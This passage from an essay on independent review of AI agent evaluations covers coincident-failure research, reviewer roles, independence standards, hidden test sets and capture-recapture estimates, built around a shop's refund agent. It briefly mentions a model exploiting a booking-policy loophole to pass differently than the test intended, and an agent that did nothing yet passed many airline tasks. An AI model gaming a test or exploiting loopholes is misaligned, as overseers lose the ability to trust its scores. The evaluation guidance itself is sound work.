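Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the classroom programmers had followed a casual process on a small problem with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said UCLA's own experiments had produced different results.

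Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on 0.07% of tests on average, lower than any failure rate published for a UCLA experiment. They said the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing. UCLA's programs were also small by industrial standards, and its researchers had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested for independence in another set of 20 programs and also rejected it.

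In their reply, Knight and Leveson also question whether more testing will remove shared faults. Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing of eight programs was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggest this is because the people who construct the test data are probably prone to the same errors as the programmers.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, raises a better objection, which concerns the task. The interceptor program joins many of its conditions with "or". If a program correctly finds one condition true, an error in another doesn't change the result. The errors become visible only when all the other conditions are false, so they tend to appear in several programs at once. Bishop estimates that this masking could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred, which would make the 1986 task something of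 a worst case.

Masking can't be the whole explanation, because later experiments that left little room for it also found shared failures. In the NASA experiment, groups of three voting programs failed on average only four times less often than single programs. In a flight-control experiment with a better specification process and much more testing, they failed about 13 times less often. The size of the overlap depends heavily on the task and on how people do the work, so the tenfold excess found in 1986 can't be used to estimate the overlap between two reviewers of a refund agent.

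Bishop also gives more weight to the specification than Knight and Leveson did. In one experiment on software to shut down a nuclear reactor, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them were specification faults. Testing had removed most of the programmers' individual mistakes but left most of the faults that came from their shared specification. Reviewers who work from the same unclear refund policy also risk sharing errors that come from the policy.

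A second opinion can still be useful. Littlewood and colleagues note that when Knight and Leveson formed every possible group of three from their 27 programs, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than the best single programs.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI reviewers that use models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

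Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both sometimes failed, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Even so, voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Models' mistakes may differ more when they grade. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic when they checked agents' work against written criteria. The models were all strong graders, but their errors overlapped by only 16% on average for research tasks and 21% for coding tasks. The two results suggest that a team should measure the overlap on its own task rather than infer it from which vendors made the models.

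### Failures that look like successes

Some failures are invisible to every reviewer in a pool. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes each observer by a partition, which groups together situations that the observer cannot tell apart. An observer's verdict depends only on what the observer perceives, so the verdict must be the same for every situation in a group.

A reviewer who sees only the conversation and the shop's database can't distinguish a refund that the bank later rejected from one that reached the customer, and so must give both the same verdict. Asking the reviewer to list possible blind spots won't reveal this one, because the answer would be based on the same information. The reviewer can learn of it only from someone who can tell the two refunds apart.

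Another observer therefore adds to what a group can distinguish only by telling apart two situations that everyone else in the group confuses. One person with access to the payment provider's records could identify the rejected refund, while ten more people reading the same conversation and database could not. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, if the original reviewers approve every refund that looks successful, θ equals 1 for rejected refunds, and each further reviewer from that pool misses all of them.

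Mahran's mathematical argument about idealised observers sets only a minimum requirement. Someone who can see the payment records may still not look at them, or may not realise that a rejected refund matters.

### Measuring overlap, and what the models leave out

A team can measure how far two reviewers overlap by giving both the same set of known failures. Bishop describes a dependency factor that researchers used to compare pairs of software faults:

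*D* = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails)).

A *D* of 1 means independence. In the shop example, *D* is about 5.5 for two engineers and 1.4 for the engineer and the support worker.

Suppose the shop prepares 100 transcripts, each containing a known failure, and two reviewers read them separately. Each misses 30. If their misses were independent, they would share about nine, but they share 18, so *D* is 2 and the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed. The 60% is based on only 30 misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. At 11 minutes a transcript, the pace in Vaghasiya and colleagues' study, each reviewer would need about 18 hours. The exercise covers only failures somebody has already thought of, and estimating how many kinds remain unlisted takes a different method.

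Without such a measurement, the models give little more than the direction of an effect. To find θ(*x*) for a single situation, a team would need many reviewers to examine it independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the Eckhardt and Lee model as essentially conceptual for this reason. The model's results are also averages over everyone who might have done the work, so a particular pair of engineers may overlap much more or much less than 37%.

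The models also assume that the reviewers do not influence each other. If the second engineer reads the first one's notes before starting, or if the builder tells both of them what to look for, they may miss the same things even among equally difficult situations. *Extension to models of coincident failure in multiversion software* (Salako, 2012) extends the mathematics to development teams with a common influence. A company can reduce the problem by collecting each reviewer's list before the reviewers talk to each other.

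Other omissions matter more for reviewers than for programs. The calculation counts misses but not false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. It also weights situations by how often they occur, so a common $5 error can outweigh a rare $5,000 one unless the team changes the weights.

It also counts a failure as caught once either reviewer notices it, but a team can dismiss evidence of a failure, as the division that made Hubble's mirror did with the readings that showed the error.

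## Dividing the decisions among product, architecture and team roles

A second reviewer helps most when they find different things hard than the builders do, and only if the team has to act on the findings. One way to meet both conditions is to divide the decisions among three people who did not build the agent. The product reviewer decides whether the success criteria describe what users need and which failures are most serious. The architecture reviewer works out how the parts can fail and decides whether the tests could detect those failures. In the team role, a lead or peer runs the review, settles disputes and can hold a release.

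This division is a practice that no standard prescribes. Companies use other titles and split the work differently, and in a small company one person may do two of the jobs.

In the online shop, the manager who wrote the refund policy takes the product role, with help from a support worker. An engineer from the payments team takes the architecture role, and the lead of the warehouse software team takes the team role.

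### What each role can see

The refunds manager knows that "within 30 days" means 30 days from delivery, and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that each week the agent would send 40 curt replies, each causing $2 of follow-up work, and misdirect five gift refunds, each costing $60 to fix. Engineers who count failures would fix the replies first, although the misdirected refunds cost $300 a week compared with $80 for the replies.

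A technical team can overlook a problem that every user notices. In *How AI PMs and AI Engineers Collaborate on Evals*, amankhan1 recalls that the self-driving car company Cruise once deployed a model that scored perfectly on its tests but made passengers carsick with jerky movements. Nobody had written a test for how the ride felt, though the story is one practitioner's recollection.

The refunds manager's knowledge has gaps too. The manager probably doesn't know that the payment tool retries after a lost connection, or that the shop's database lists a refund as processed before the bank has accepted it. The hamel.dev guide describes a similar split, in which engineers catch tool errors and failures to retrieve the right information, while product managers catch confusing replies, unmet expectations and missing features. In one of its examples, a support agent tells a customer that an order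 has shipped but gives no tracking link. An engineer who knows that the agent can't fetch tracking links may not count this as a failure, but the guide advises reviewers to record it anyway.

The payments engineer follows a refund through every component and asks what happens if that component fails and whether the grader would detect the failure. Sometimes the tests are at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public test suite. A researcher at Anthropic looked into the result and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness, so their expected results couldn't be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. A product manager who saw only the 42% would have had little reason to suspect the grader.

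But the payments engineer has much the same training as the builders and may never have handled a gift return. This reviewer mainly adds knowledge of a part of the system that the builders know less well.

The warehouse team's lead does not need to know much about refunds or payments. The lead looks for problems in how the others reached their conclusions, such as an unanswered objection, a score from an older version of the agent, or a success criterion changed the day after a bad result. Someone in the team role could have insisted on an explanation of Hubble's conflicting readings, but would still have needed others to recognise the technical problem.

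### Three checkpoints for the refund agent

Each role makes its decision at a checkpoint, where work stops until someone other than the builder approves it.

| Checkpoint | Question | Evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria (product decides) | If the agent met every condition, would customers and the shop get what they need? | The refund policy, old support tickets, a list of failures ranked by cost | Approve; revise; give the agent a narrower job |
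| Evidence (architecture decides) | If the agent failed in a known way, would a test show it? | A map of the system, the test environment, the data the grader reads, trial runs with planted faults | Sufficient; insufficient; not testable before release |
| Release (the team role decides) | Is this version fit to serve customers, and who has accepted the remaining risks? | Results for each condition, open objections, changes since the tests | Release; release with limits; hold |

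The shop holds the criteria checkpoint before its engineers build anything. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* recommends this order and compares it to writing tests before code. The refunds manager reads the engineers' draft criteria and corrects the 30-day rule. The support worker brings 50 tickets from January. Six of them concern gifts, so the manager returns the draft and asks the engineers to add a condition on who receives the refund.

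The engineers answer that the agent cannot reliably tell who paid when the person writing is not the buyer. The manager then requires the agent to pass every gift return to a member of staff, and counts the task as failed if the agent pays anyone. The manager also rules that the amount has to be right every time. The shop automates less than it had planned, but the person responsible for refunds has made that choice. Later changes to the criteria go back to the manager, who records the date and the reason.

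At the evidence checkpoint, the payments engineer plants five faults, three in copies of the agent and two in the simulated shop. One copy enters dollars where the tool expects cents, one refunds a split payment to a single card, and one pays out on a gift return. In the simulated shop, the payment service drops a connection and the agent pays twice, and the bank rejects a refund two days after the ticket closes. A good test suite would catch all five faults, but this one catches only the three faulty copies. It misses the double payment because no task covers a dropped connection, and it misses the rejected refund because the grader still reads only the shop's own database.

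The payments engineer decides that the evidence is insufficient. Within a day, the builders add tasks in which connections drop. Checking for late rejections takes longer, because the grader needs access to the payment provider's records and the provider won't grant it for a month. The engineer records late rejections as not testable before release, so the lead will know about them.

The agent then scores 38 out of 40, and both failures are overpayments. The lead holds the release because the manager has already ruled that every amount must be right. Two weeks later, a corrected version gets all the amounts right. But nobody has tested for late rejections, and the Christmas returns are about to start. The lead approves a limited release in which the agent can issue up to 100 refunds a week, each for $50 or less. A clerk phones the payment provider three days after each refund to check it.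 The approval expires at the end of January so that the limited release doesn't become permanent by default.

Banks have a similar option for the statistical models they use to estimate risks and values. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) expects a bank to validate a model before using it, but recognises that this may not be possible when a business need is urgent. The bank should then inform the relevant people of the model's limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

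Some disputes between the roles are about what the agent should do rather than about facts. In an airline task from τ²-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result, but failed the test as written. An architect can explain what the agent did, but the product role should decide whether the airline wants its agent to use loopholes. amankhan1 suggests naming a tiebreaker in advance for when the test gives a good score and people disagree, and notes that this person is often the product manager or a subject expert.

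In the shop, the manager has the final say on what counts as a good refund, and the payments engineer has the final say on whether a test can detect a failure. The lead decides whether an unresolved disagreement should hold the release. The shop's director can overrule the lead, but only in writing and with a reason, so there is a record of who accepted the risk.

### Kinds and grades of independence

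The shop's three reviewers did not build the agent, but they work for the same company as the people who did. Whether that is independent enough depends on the kind of independence. An appendix to the 2004 edition of standard 1012, on verification and validation, from the engineers' association IEEE (2005), distinguishes three kinds:

- **Technical independence** means that the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools, or first check shared tools for errors that could hide faults. The payments engineer would have to check that the builders' simulated bank can reject a refund at all.
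- **Managerial independence** means that the reviewers belong to a separate organisation and choose what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and to management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
- **Financial independence** means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so the developers can't spend it on late repairs.

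A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack the others. The support worker has never seen the agent's code or instructions and so brings a fresh view. But if the engineering manager in charge of the agent also sets the support worker's hours, that manager can end the review by cutting those hours.

NASA's handbook names the same three kinds but calls the financial one "cost". NASA reports that problems on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were discovered well into operations, although its best engineers had worked on both. It attributes such discoveries to new tools, new methods of analysis and new perspectives. The account is based on NASA's own experience running an independent verification programme, and it doesn't separate the effect of new people from that of new tools.

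IEEE also grades five common arrangements by how much of each kind they provide.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor, which also manages development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
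| Internal | Staff of the developer's own organisation, preferably people who did not work on the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff of the developer's organisation who attend its reviews and check that it follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The shop uses internal reviewers, who have the advantage of already knowing the system. IEEE warns that such reviewers may share the developers' assumptions and so miss the same errors, that colleagues may press them to be lenient, and that their budget may be spent on development.

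The 2004 edition associates the classical form with errors that could lead to the loss of lives, a mission or a great deal of money, and the modified form with the next level down on its scale. Errors that cause only "some financial" loss can also reach that lower level if the conditions behind them arise often enough. A refund agent that regularly overpaid might therefore need more independent checking than the shop has given it. The scale and the definitions are both in advisory appendices, so the shop could decide otherwise.

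ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades independence by the reviewer's distance from the author of the work. In its 2018 edition, the lower grades require only a different person. The next grade, I2, requires someone who does not report to the same direct superior. I3 requires someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority. The required grade generally rises with the danger of a fault. The payments engineer would meet I2 if the payments team has its own manager, but would not meet I3 if both teams belong to one department.

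NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls for less independence. It recommends regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. It also describes separating the people who build and use models from those who verify and validate them as a best practice, and notes that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. An engineer who had never worked on the agent could meet the minimum. That engineer would have some technical independence but might share a manager and budget with the builders.

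The Federal Reserve's guidance defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes throughout a model's life. They need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. The support worker knows gift returns well and is independent of the builders, but probably could not stop a release. The shop therefore has the refunds manager decide the criteria.

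The guidance also says that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on organisational structure. This is a fair warning against relying on job titles, since a separate department can do careless work. But structure matters when a careful reviewer finds something unwelcome, because it determines who hears about the finding and who can ignore it.

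### What the current versions say about AI agents

None of these documents contains a ready-made rule for reviewing AI agents. IEEE (2025) published the current edition of its standard, IEEE 1012-2024, in August 2025. Its keywords include artificial intelligence, machine learning and independent verification and validation, but not agents. The three kinds of independence in the 2004 edition also appear in the 2012 edition, which is the source for *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, part of a Malaysian government handbook. *Guiding Principles* requires IV&V providers to be independent and to be seen as independent.

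NIST's framework is voluntary and applies to AI systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it can cover a refund agent. NIST is now revising the framework. In 2026, NIST also asked engineers, compliance officers and others what difficulties they have measuring and evaluating agents, which suggests detailed requirements are some way off.

The Federal Reserve explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance it issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, which replaced a well-known 2011 letter. It describes these systems in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks are to rely on their wider risk management to choose controls for them. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with a refund agent can borrow the idea of effective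 challenge, but it can't cite the guidance as a rule that its agent has met.

A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim that its review of an agent "follows" one of these documents. The buyer can learn more by asking who the reviewers report to, who pays them and what they have refused.

### Who owns the tests

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing the work of testing agents. It found that the most effective was for dedicated evaluation teams to own the core infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts contribute most of the tasks and run the tests. The company argues that the people closest to the product's requirements and users are best placed to define success. It encourages product managers, salespeople and customer success managers to submit tasks with the help of a coding agent.

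This lets the shop collect tasks easily from its support staff, while people who don't depend on a good score control the testing software. But a product team can still write the tasks for its own agent, run them and read the results, so the arrangement doesn't by itself provide an independent check. Anthropic bases its preference on experience and doesn't compare how many failures each arrangement caught.

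Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's hamel.dev guide recommends a simpler arrangement for most small and medium-sized companies. One subject expert, called a "benevolent dictator", has the final say on quality. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Having a single expert prevents conflicting verdicts and long arguments. If a team thinks it needs five experts to judge one interaction, the product's scope may be too broad, according to the guide.

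One expert also has one set of blind spots. The earlier calculations are compatible with Husain and Shankar's advice, because they concern finding problems, while the advice is mainly about deciding what counts as a problem. At the shop, the support worker, the payments engineer and the builders can each list possible failures before they talk to each other, and the refunds manager can then decide which ones matter. Husain and Shankar also expect their expert to take advice.

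Larger companies may need several experts, for example one for each country they serve. Husain and Shankar advise them to judge the same examples separately, discuss the disagreements, and amend the written criteria. If the experts still disagree, one of them decides and records the reason. To measure agreement, the guide recommends Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

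where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two experts each pass 90 of 100 transcripts and give the same verdict on 86. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. The experts agree only slightly more often than chance would predict, although 86% sounds reassuring.

amankhan1 prefers shared ownership, in which the product manager decides what to measure, the engineer decides how, and both answer for why it matters. The post recommends that they judge examples together, because a product manager may mark a reply as unhelpful when an engineer sees only that it is factually correct. Joint sessions are useful for settling what a criterion means, but for finding failures the two should reach separate verdicts first.

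A very small team can't fill three roles. *The Missing Piece in AI Agent Development*, a forum post, describes a two-person team split across the country, in which the writer missed problems until the model ran or the partner took a look. Two people can at least review each other's agents, and a customer or a former support worker might take the product role for an afternoon.

### The case for keeping evaluation inside the product team

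Some practitioners think the people who build a product should evaluate it. Wang, in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, argues that an agent's quality emerges over long use, so a score for one reply cannot explain why a user came back three days later or gave up halfway through a task. In Wang's view, the evidence is in the product's own records, and only people close to users can interpret it. Wang also sees a company's definition of success as a valuable asset that it should not hand to a supplier. Wang co-founded the AI company Kaon AI and offers no data to support the argument.

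Husain and Shankar make a related argument against outsourcing the review of an agent's failures. They say outside staff often judge superficially, because written instructions never fully capture an expert's knowledge of users, and that the team that could fix the agent stops seeing how it fails. Their guide makes exceptions for mechanical work, such as checking that an email address is valid, and for hiring outside experts who join the company's own process. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its systems for medical content.

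These are good reasons to base the tests on knowledge of users, but weaker reasons to let the builder approve its own release. Wang mainly criticizes general-purpose scores from outside suppliers. The shop's refunds manager and support worker are not outsiders in that sense, and they know the customers better than the engineers do.

The measures Wang favours can also reward the wrong behaviour. A customer who is refunded $50 too much is quite likely to buy from the company again, so a team that judged its refund agent by how many customers buy again might count overpayments as a success. Live signals also arrive only after the agent has dealt with real customers, which is late if the mistake is expensive.

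The shop can let the builders own the tests they run every day, which they need to work quickly, and reserve the three checkpoints for the criteria and evidence that decide a release. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, does something similar within one company. Its product team defined the criteria for the AI judges, which assess whether the agent avoided breaking anything, did what the user asked and did it well. People check the judges periodically.

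### What a second reviewer is worth

Suppose the first engineer has finished reviewing the agent, and there is a 10% chance that a serious gap remains, which would cost the shop $300,000 if it reached customers. The expected loss is 0.10 × $300,000, or $30,000. If the team fixes everything a second reviewer finds, that reviewer's value is $30,000 multiplied by the share of such gaps they would catch.

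At the miss rates given earlier, a second engineer catches about 63% of what the first one missed, while the support worker catches about 91%.

- Second engineer: $30,000 × 0.63 = $18,900.
- Support worker: $30,000 × 0.91 = $27,300.

The difference of $8,400 comes entirely from what each reviewer finds hard.

If either person needs 30 hours at $100 an hour, and a week's delay costs the shop another $4,000 in wages that the agent would have saved, the review costs $7,000. After that cost, the second engineer's review is worth $11,900 and the support worker's $20,300. The support worker's review pays for itself if the chance of a serious gap is above about 2.6%, and the second engineer's if it is above about 3.7%. If the agent could lose the shop at most $5,000, neither review would be worth the money.

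The same arithmetic shows when to stop adding reviewers. Once the support worker has finished, a second engineer would catch only about another 5% of the original gaps, worth roughly $1,600, which is much less than the review would cost.

The figures are sensitive to two assumptions. One is that the average miss rates of 37% and 9% apply to this gap. Those averages cover both ordinary and awkward situations, and a gap that costs $300,000 may well be an awkward one. In the earlier example, a second engineer misses half of the awkward gaps and the support worker misses a tenth. At those rates, the engineer's value falls to $15,000, while the support worker's hardly changes, at $27,000.

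The other assumption is that the team acts on the reviewer's findings. If it acts on only half of the support worker's findings, that review is worth $13,650, less than a review by a second engineer whose findings all lead to repairs. The two reviews are worth the same when the team acts on about 69% of the support worker's findings. A company that brings in someone with a different view can easily lose the advantage if it gives that person no authority.

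In practice, the probability and the loss are guesses, and a team that wants to skip the review can guess low. It is safer for the product role to estimate the loss, and to do so before anyone sees the agent's score.

### Signs of an empty checkpoint

A company can have all three roles on paper and still leave every decision to the builder. The easiest way to check for this is to look at the dates. If the shop announces a Monday launch and asks for the payments engineer's review on the Thursday before, the engineer has no time to plant faults and will probably read the builders' summary instead. Any objection would also mean retracting the announcement. It is also a bad sign if the refunds manager approved the criteria after the first test results came in, because the builders already knew which conditions the agent would fail.

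A reviewer who cannot refuse a release can only give advice. The simplest test of that power is to ask when the reviewer last held a release and what happened next. With the invented figures above, the support worker would find a serious gap in about 9% of releases. The chance of finding none in 20 releases is 0.909²⁰, or about 15%, so a short run of approvals is weak evidence that the reviewer cannot refuse. In 50 releases, the chance is under 1%. A long unbroken run could still mean that the builders are unusually good, which the shop can check by adding a known fault to the next version it submits for review. Another warning sign is that the builder reads and edits the reviewer's report before management sees it, which would breach IEEE's condition for managerial independence.

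An empty checkpoint is hardest to recognise when the builder supplies the criteria, because the reviewer may still do thorough work. Suppose the lead receives the 40 tasks, the three original conditions and the results in one folder. The lead can rerun every task, confirm that the agent passed 38 of them and sign an accurate report without learning that people return gifts. One way to check for this is to compare the approved criteria with the builder's first draft. If the two are identical release after release, the product role has probably added nothing. It also helps to ask the reviewers to name a failure missing from the builder's list and say where they learned of it.

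## Having success criteria written by people who have not seen the agent

Reviewers can more easily name failures missing from the builder's list if they haven't read it yet. According to a guide on hamel.dev, people who start from a detailed list can become so absorbed in checking its items that they overlook other problems. For a similar reason, the guide recommends that people annotate at least 30 transcripts themselves before letting an AI assistant suggest failures.

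The shop can therefore ask its engineers and its support worker to write separate lists of failures and pass conditions. Neither side sees the other's list until both have finished.

| Step | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a one-page brief | Refunds manager | 2 |
| 2. List failures and pass conditions separately | Engineers (24 types of failure), support worker (18 types) | 7 |
| 3. Compare the lists and settle differences in writing | One engineer, the support worker, the refunds manager | 6 |
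| 4. Write three tasks for each type of failure and hide a third of the tasks | Support worker, a tester from another team | 23 |
| 5. Grade the same 20 attempts separately | Support worker, refunds manager | 7 |

At $100 an hour, the 45 hours cost $4,500. About half of that pays for writing the tasks, which the shop would need anyway. The hours are rough estimates. Step 2 allows ten minutes for each type of failure, and step 5 uses the figure of 11 minutes per task from Vaghasiya and colleagues' study.

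### Choosing and briefing the authors

The people who write the criteria should know what happens to customers after the agent finishes. Support staff hear the complaints, accounts clerks see which payments fail to arrive, and customers know what confused them.

Experts and lay users notice different things. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used such services to write criteria for AI-generated advice. Participants spent about ten minutes on each request before seeing any answers. The dietitians set thresholds, such as recommending only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar. They also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions the AI should ask, while their lay counterparts wrote none. The lay participants wrote an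 average of 1.8 criteria about visual formatting, which the dietitians didn't mention.

The researchers gave the same requests to five language models, and the criteria the models wrote mostly restated the requests. AI assistants that can read the agent's code have a different weakness. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that coding assistants without special guidance produced more than 12 measures per agent and favoured measures such as response time over success at the task.

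Some public test suites already use outside authors. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and *RubricCraft* (2026) lists several other suites that rely on subject experts.

The brief should describe what customers need, what the agent may do, and what has gone wrong before. It should leave out the code, the agent's instructions and the existing tests. The support worker needs to know about the $100 limit, but not how the agent looks up an order. For past incidents, the brief should say what happened to the customer and omit the engineers' diagnosis. The refunds manager chooses the incidents, because the engineers might pass on their blind spots if they chose.

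### Writing and comparing the lists

Each criterion describes a situation and a condition that someone can check afterwards. "Handles gifts well" is too vague, but "pays nobody and passes the request to a member of staff" is specific enough.

| Situation | Engineers' pass condition | Support worker's pass condition | Written decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp ordered 33 days ago, delivered 26 days ago | Refuse | Refund | Refund, because the policy counts from delivery |
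| Order paid with two cards | Refund within the limit | Each card gets back what it paid | Support worker's version |
| Gift return | Not listed | Pay nobody and pass to staff | Support worker's version |
| Payment tool loses its connection | Exactly one refund | Not listed | Engineers' version |
| Customer asks how refunds work | Not listed | Explain the policy and pay nothing | Support worker's version |

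The lamp example shows why the two sides should write down conditions as well as situations. Both listed late returns but disagreed about the policy, which no one would have noticed by comparing only the headings. The record keeps both versions and the reason for the decision, and the refunds manager approves the final list.

In the last row, the agent should not act. All of the shop's original tasks required a refund, so the new list also needs cases involving customers who have already received one, orders that belong to someone else, and returns that really are too late. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the instructions and the tests. To test whether a model declines the right questions, hamel.dev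 suggests using roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones, although variety and difficulty matter more than the exact ratio.

These tasks should also require that the customer gets a correct explanation or reaches a member of staff. Otherwise, an agent that does nothing will pass them, as one did on many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

### Finding vague criteria

The support worker and the refunds manager then grade the same 20 attempts without discussing them. Suppose they disagree on seven attempts because one criterion is "the reply is helpful". They replace it with "the reply states the amount, the card and the expected date", grade the attempts again, and disagree on one. When a criterion changes, hamel.dev recommends regrading every example the change affects.

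Practice alone may not solve the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people grading a chatbot over successive rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. Some confused correctness with depth, and relevance with agreement.

A criterion can also fail because the task leaves out something the grader checks. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script but doesn't say where to save it, when the tests check only one location. The company recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every grader. An author who has never seen the code is well placed to notice missing details in a task, because they can't fill them in from memory.

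Agreement shows that a criterion is clear, but not that it is right. Two graders could agree that the agent should refuse the lamp because both had misread the policy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the criteria a panel of AI judges disagreed about made the judges agree more with each other, but no more with humans.

### Keeping some tests hidden

The two lists contain 30 different types of failure, and three tasks for each type make 90. The engineers receive 60 tasks, two of each type. The tester from the other team keeps the remaining 30 as held-out tests.

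The engineers still receive every requirement in writing. They should know that gift returns go to staff, but not that the hidden task involves a grandmother returning a coat. If nobody told them the rule about gift returns, a failure might only show that they didn't know it.

The agent might pass 57 of the 60 visible tasks (95%) and 24 of the 30 hidden ones (80%). If its nine failures were spread at random across the 90 tasks, six or more would be in the hidden set only about 3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the engineers have fitted the agent to the tasks they could see.

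A hidden test set becomes less reliable with use, because engineers learn something about its tasks each time they see a score and change the agent in response, even if they never read the tasks. The tester should run the hidden set only before a release, report the total score and the types of failure without revealing the tasks' wording, and replace any task whose details become known.

### Estimating what both lists missed

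Biologists use capture and recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. In a lake, for example, they catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If two thirds of the second catch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about two thirds of the fish in the lake.

The engineers' list works as the first catch and the support worker's as the second. Of the 18 types the support worker listed, 12 were also on the engineers' list, so the engineers seem to have found two thirds of all types. Their 24 types would then be two thirds of 36. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ items on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimated total is

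*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 24 × 18 / 12 = 36.

The lists contain 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different types, which leaves about six that nobody has listed. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard approximate 95% confidence interval for the total runs from the 30 already known to about 43, so anywhere from zero to about 13 types could be unlisted.

The formula assumes that finding a type on one list makes it no more or less likely to appear on the other. Blind spots that both sides share break that assumption. Suppose there are nine more types that neither side could have thought of, such as refunds that the bank rejects days later. They would not change any of the three counts, so the estimate would still be 36 when the true number was 45.

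The same thing happens, less starkly, when some types are merely easier to find than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If both sides find a type *c* times as often as independence predicts, then

12/*N* = *c* × (24/*N*) × (18/*N*), so *N* = *c* × 36.

With a *c* of 1.25, the true total is again 45, and 15 types are missing rather than six.

The brief can cause the same error. If both sides copied four of the 12 shared types from the same file of past incidents, those four are not evidence of how well either side searches. Without them, the estimate is 20 × 14 / 8 = 35, and adding the four back gives 39.

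The estimate can also be too high. If engineers list only technical faults and support staff list only customers' problems, the two lists will overlap very little, which raises the estimate. It also depends on how people match the entries. If they decided that only ten types were the same, the estimate would rise to 43.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document or program. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared such estimates with the actual numbers of defects in real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The researchers recommended a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

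El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) simulated the two-person case in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. They favoured an estimator that, like the formula above, lets the inspectors differ in ability. Using it to decide whether to inspect again worked better than never inspecting again.

The shop should likewise treat its estimate as a reason to look again rather than as a count. It could ask an accounts clerk for a third list. If the clerk lists 15 types and 11 are already among the 30, the new estimate is 30 × 15 / 11, or about 41, and the four new types are useful whatever the total is. An estimate of zero missing types would not justify stopping, because two people with the same blind spots can write identical lists.

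### Criteria drift

The main objection to writing criteria in advance is that people don't fully know what they want until they see what the agent does. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift", because people need criteria to grade outputs but change them as they grade.

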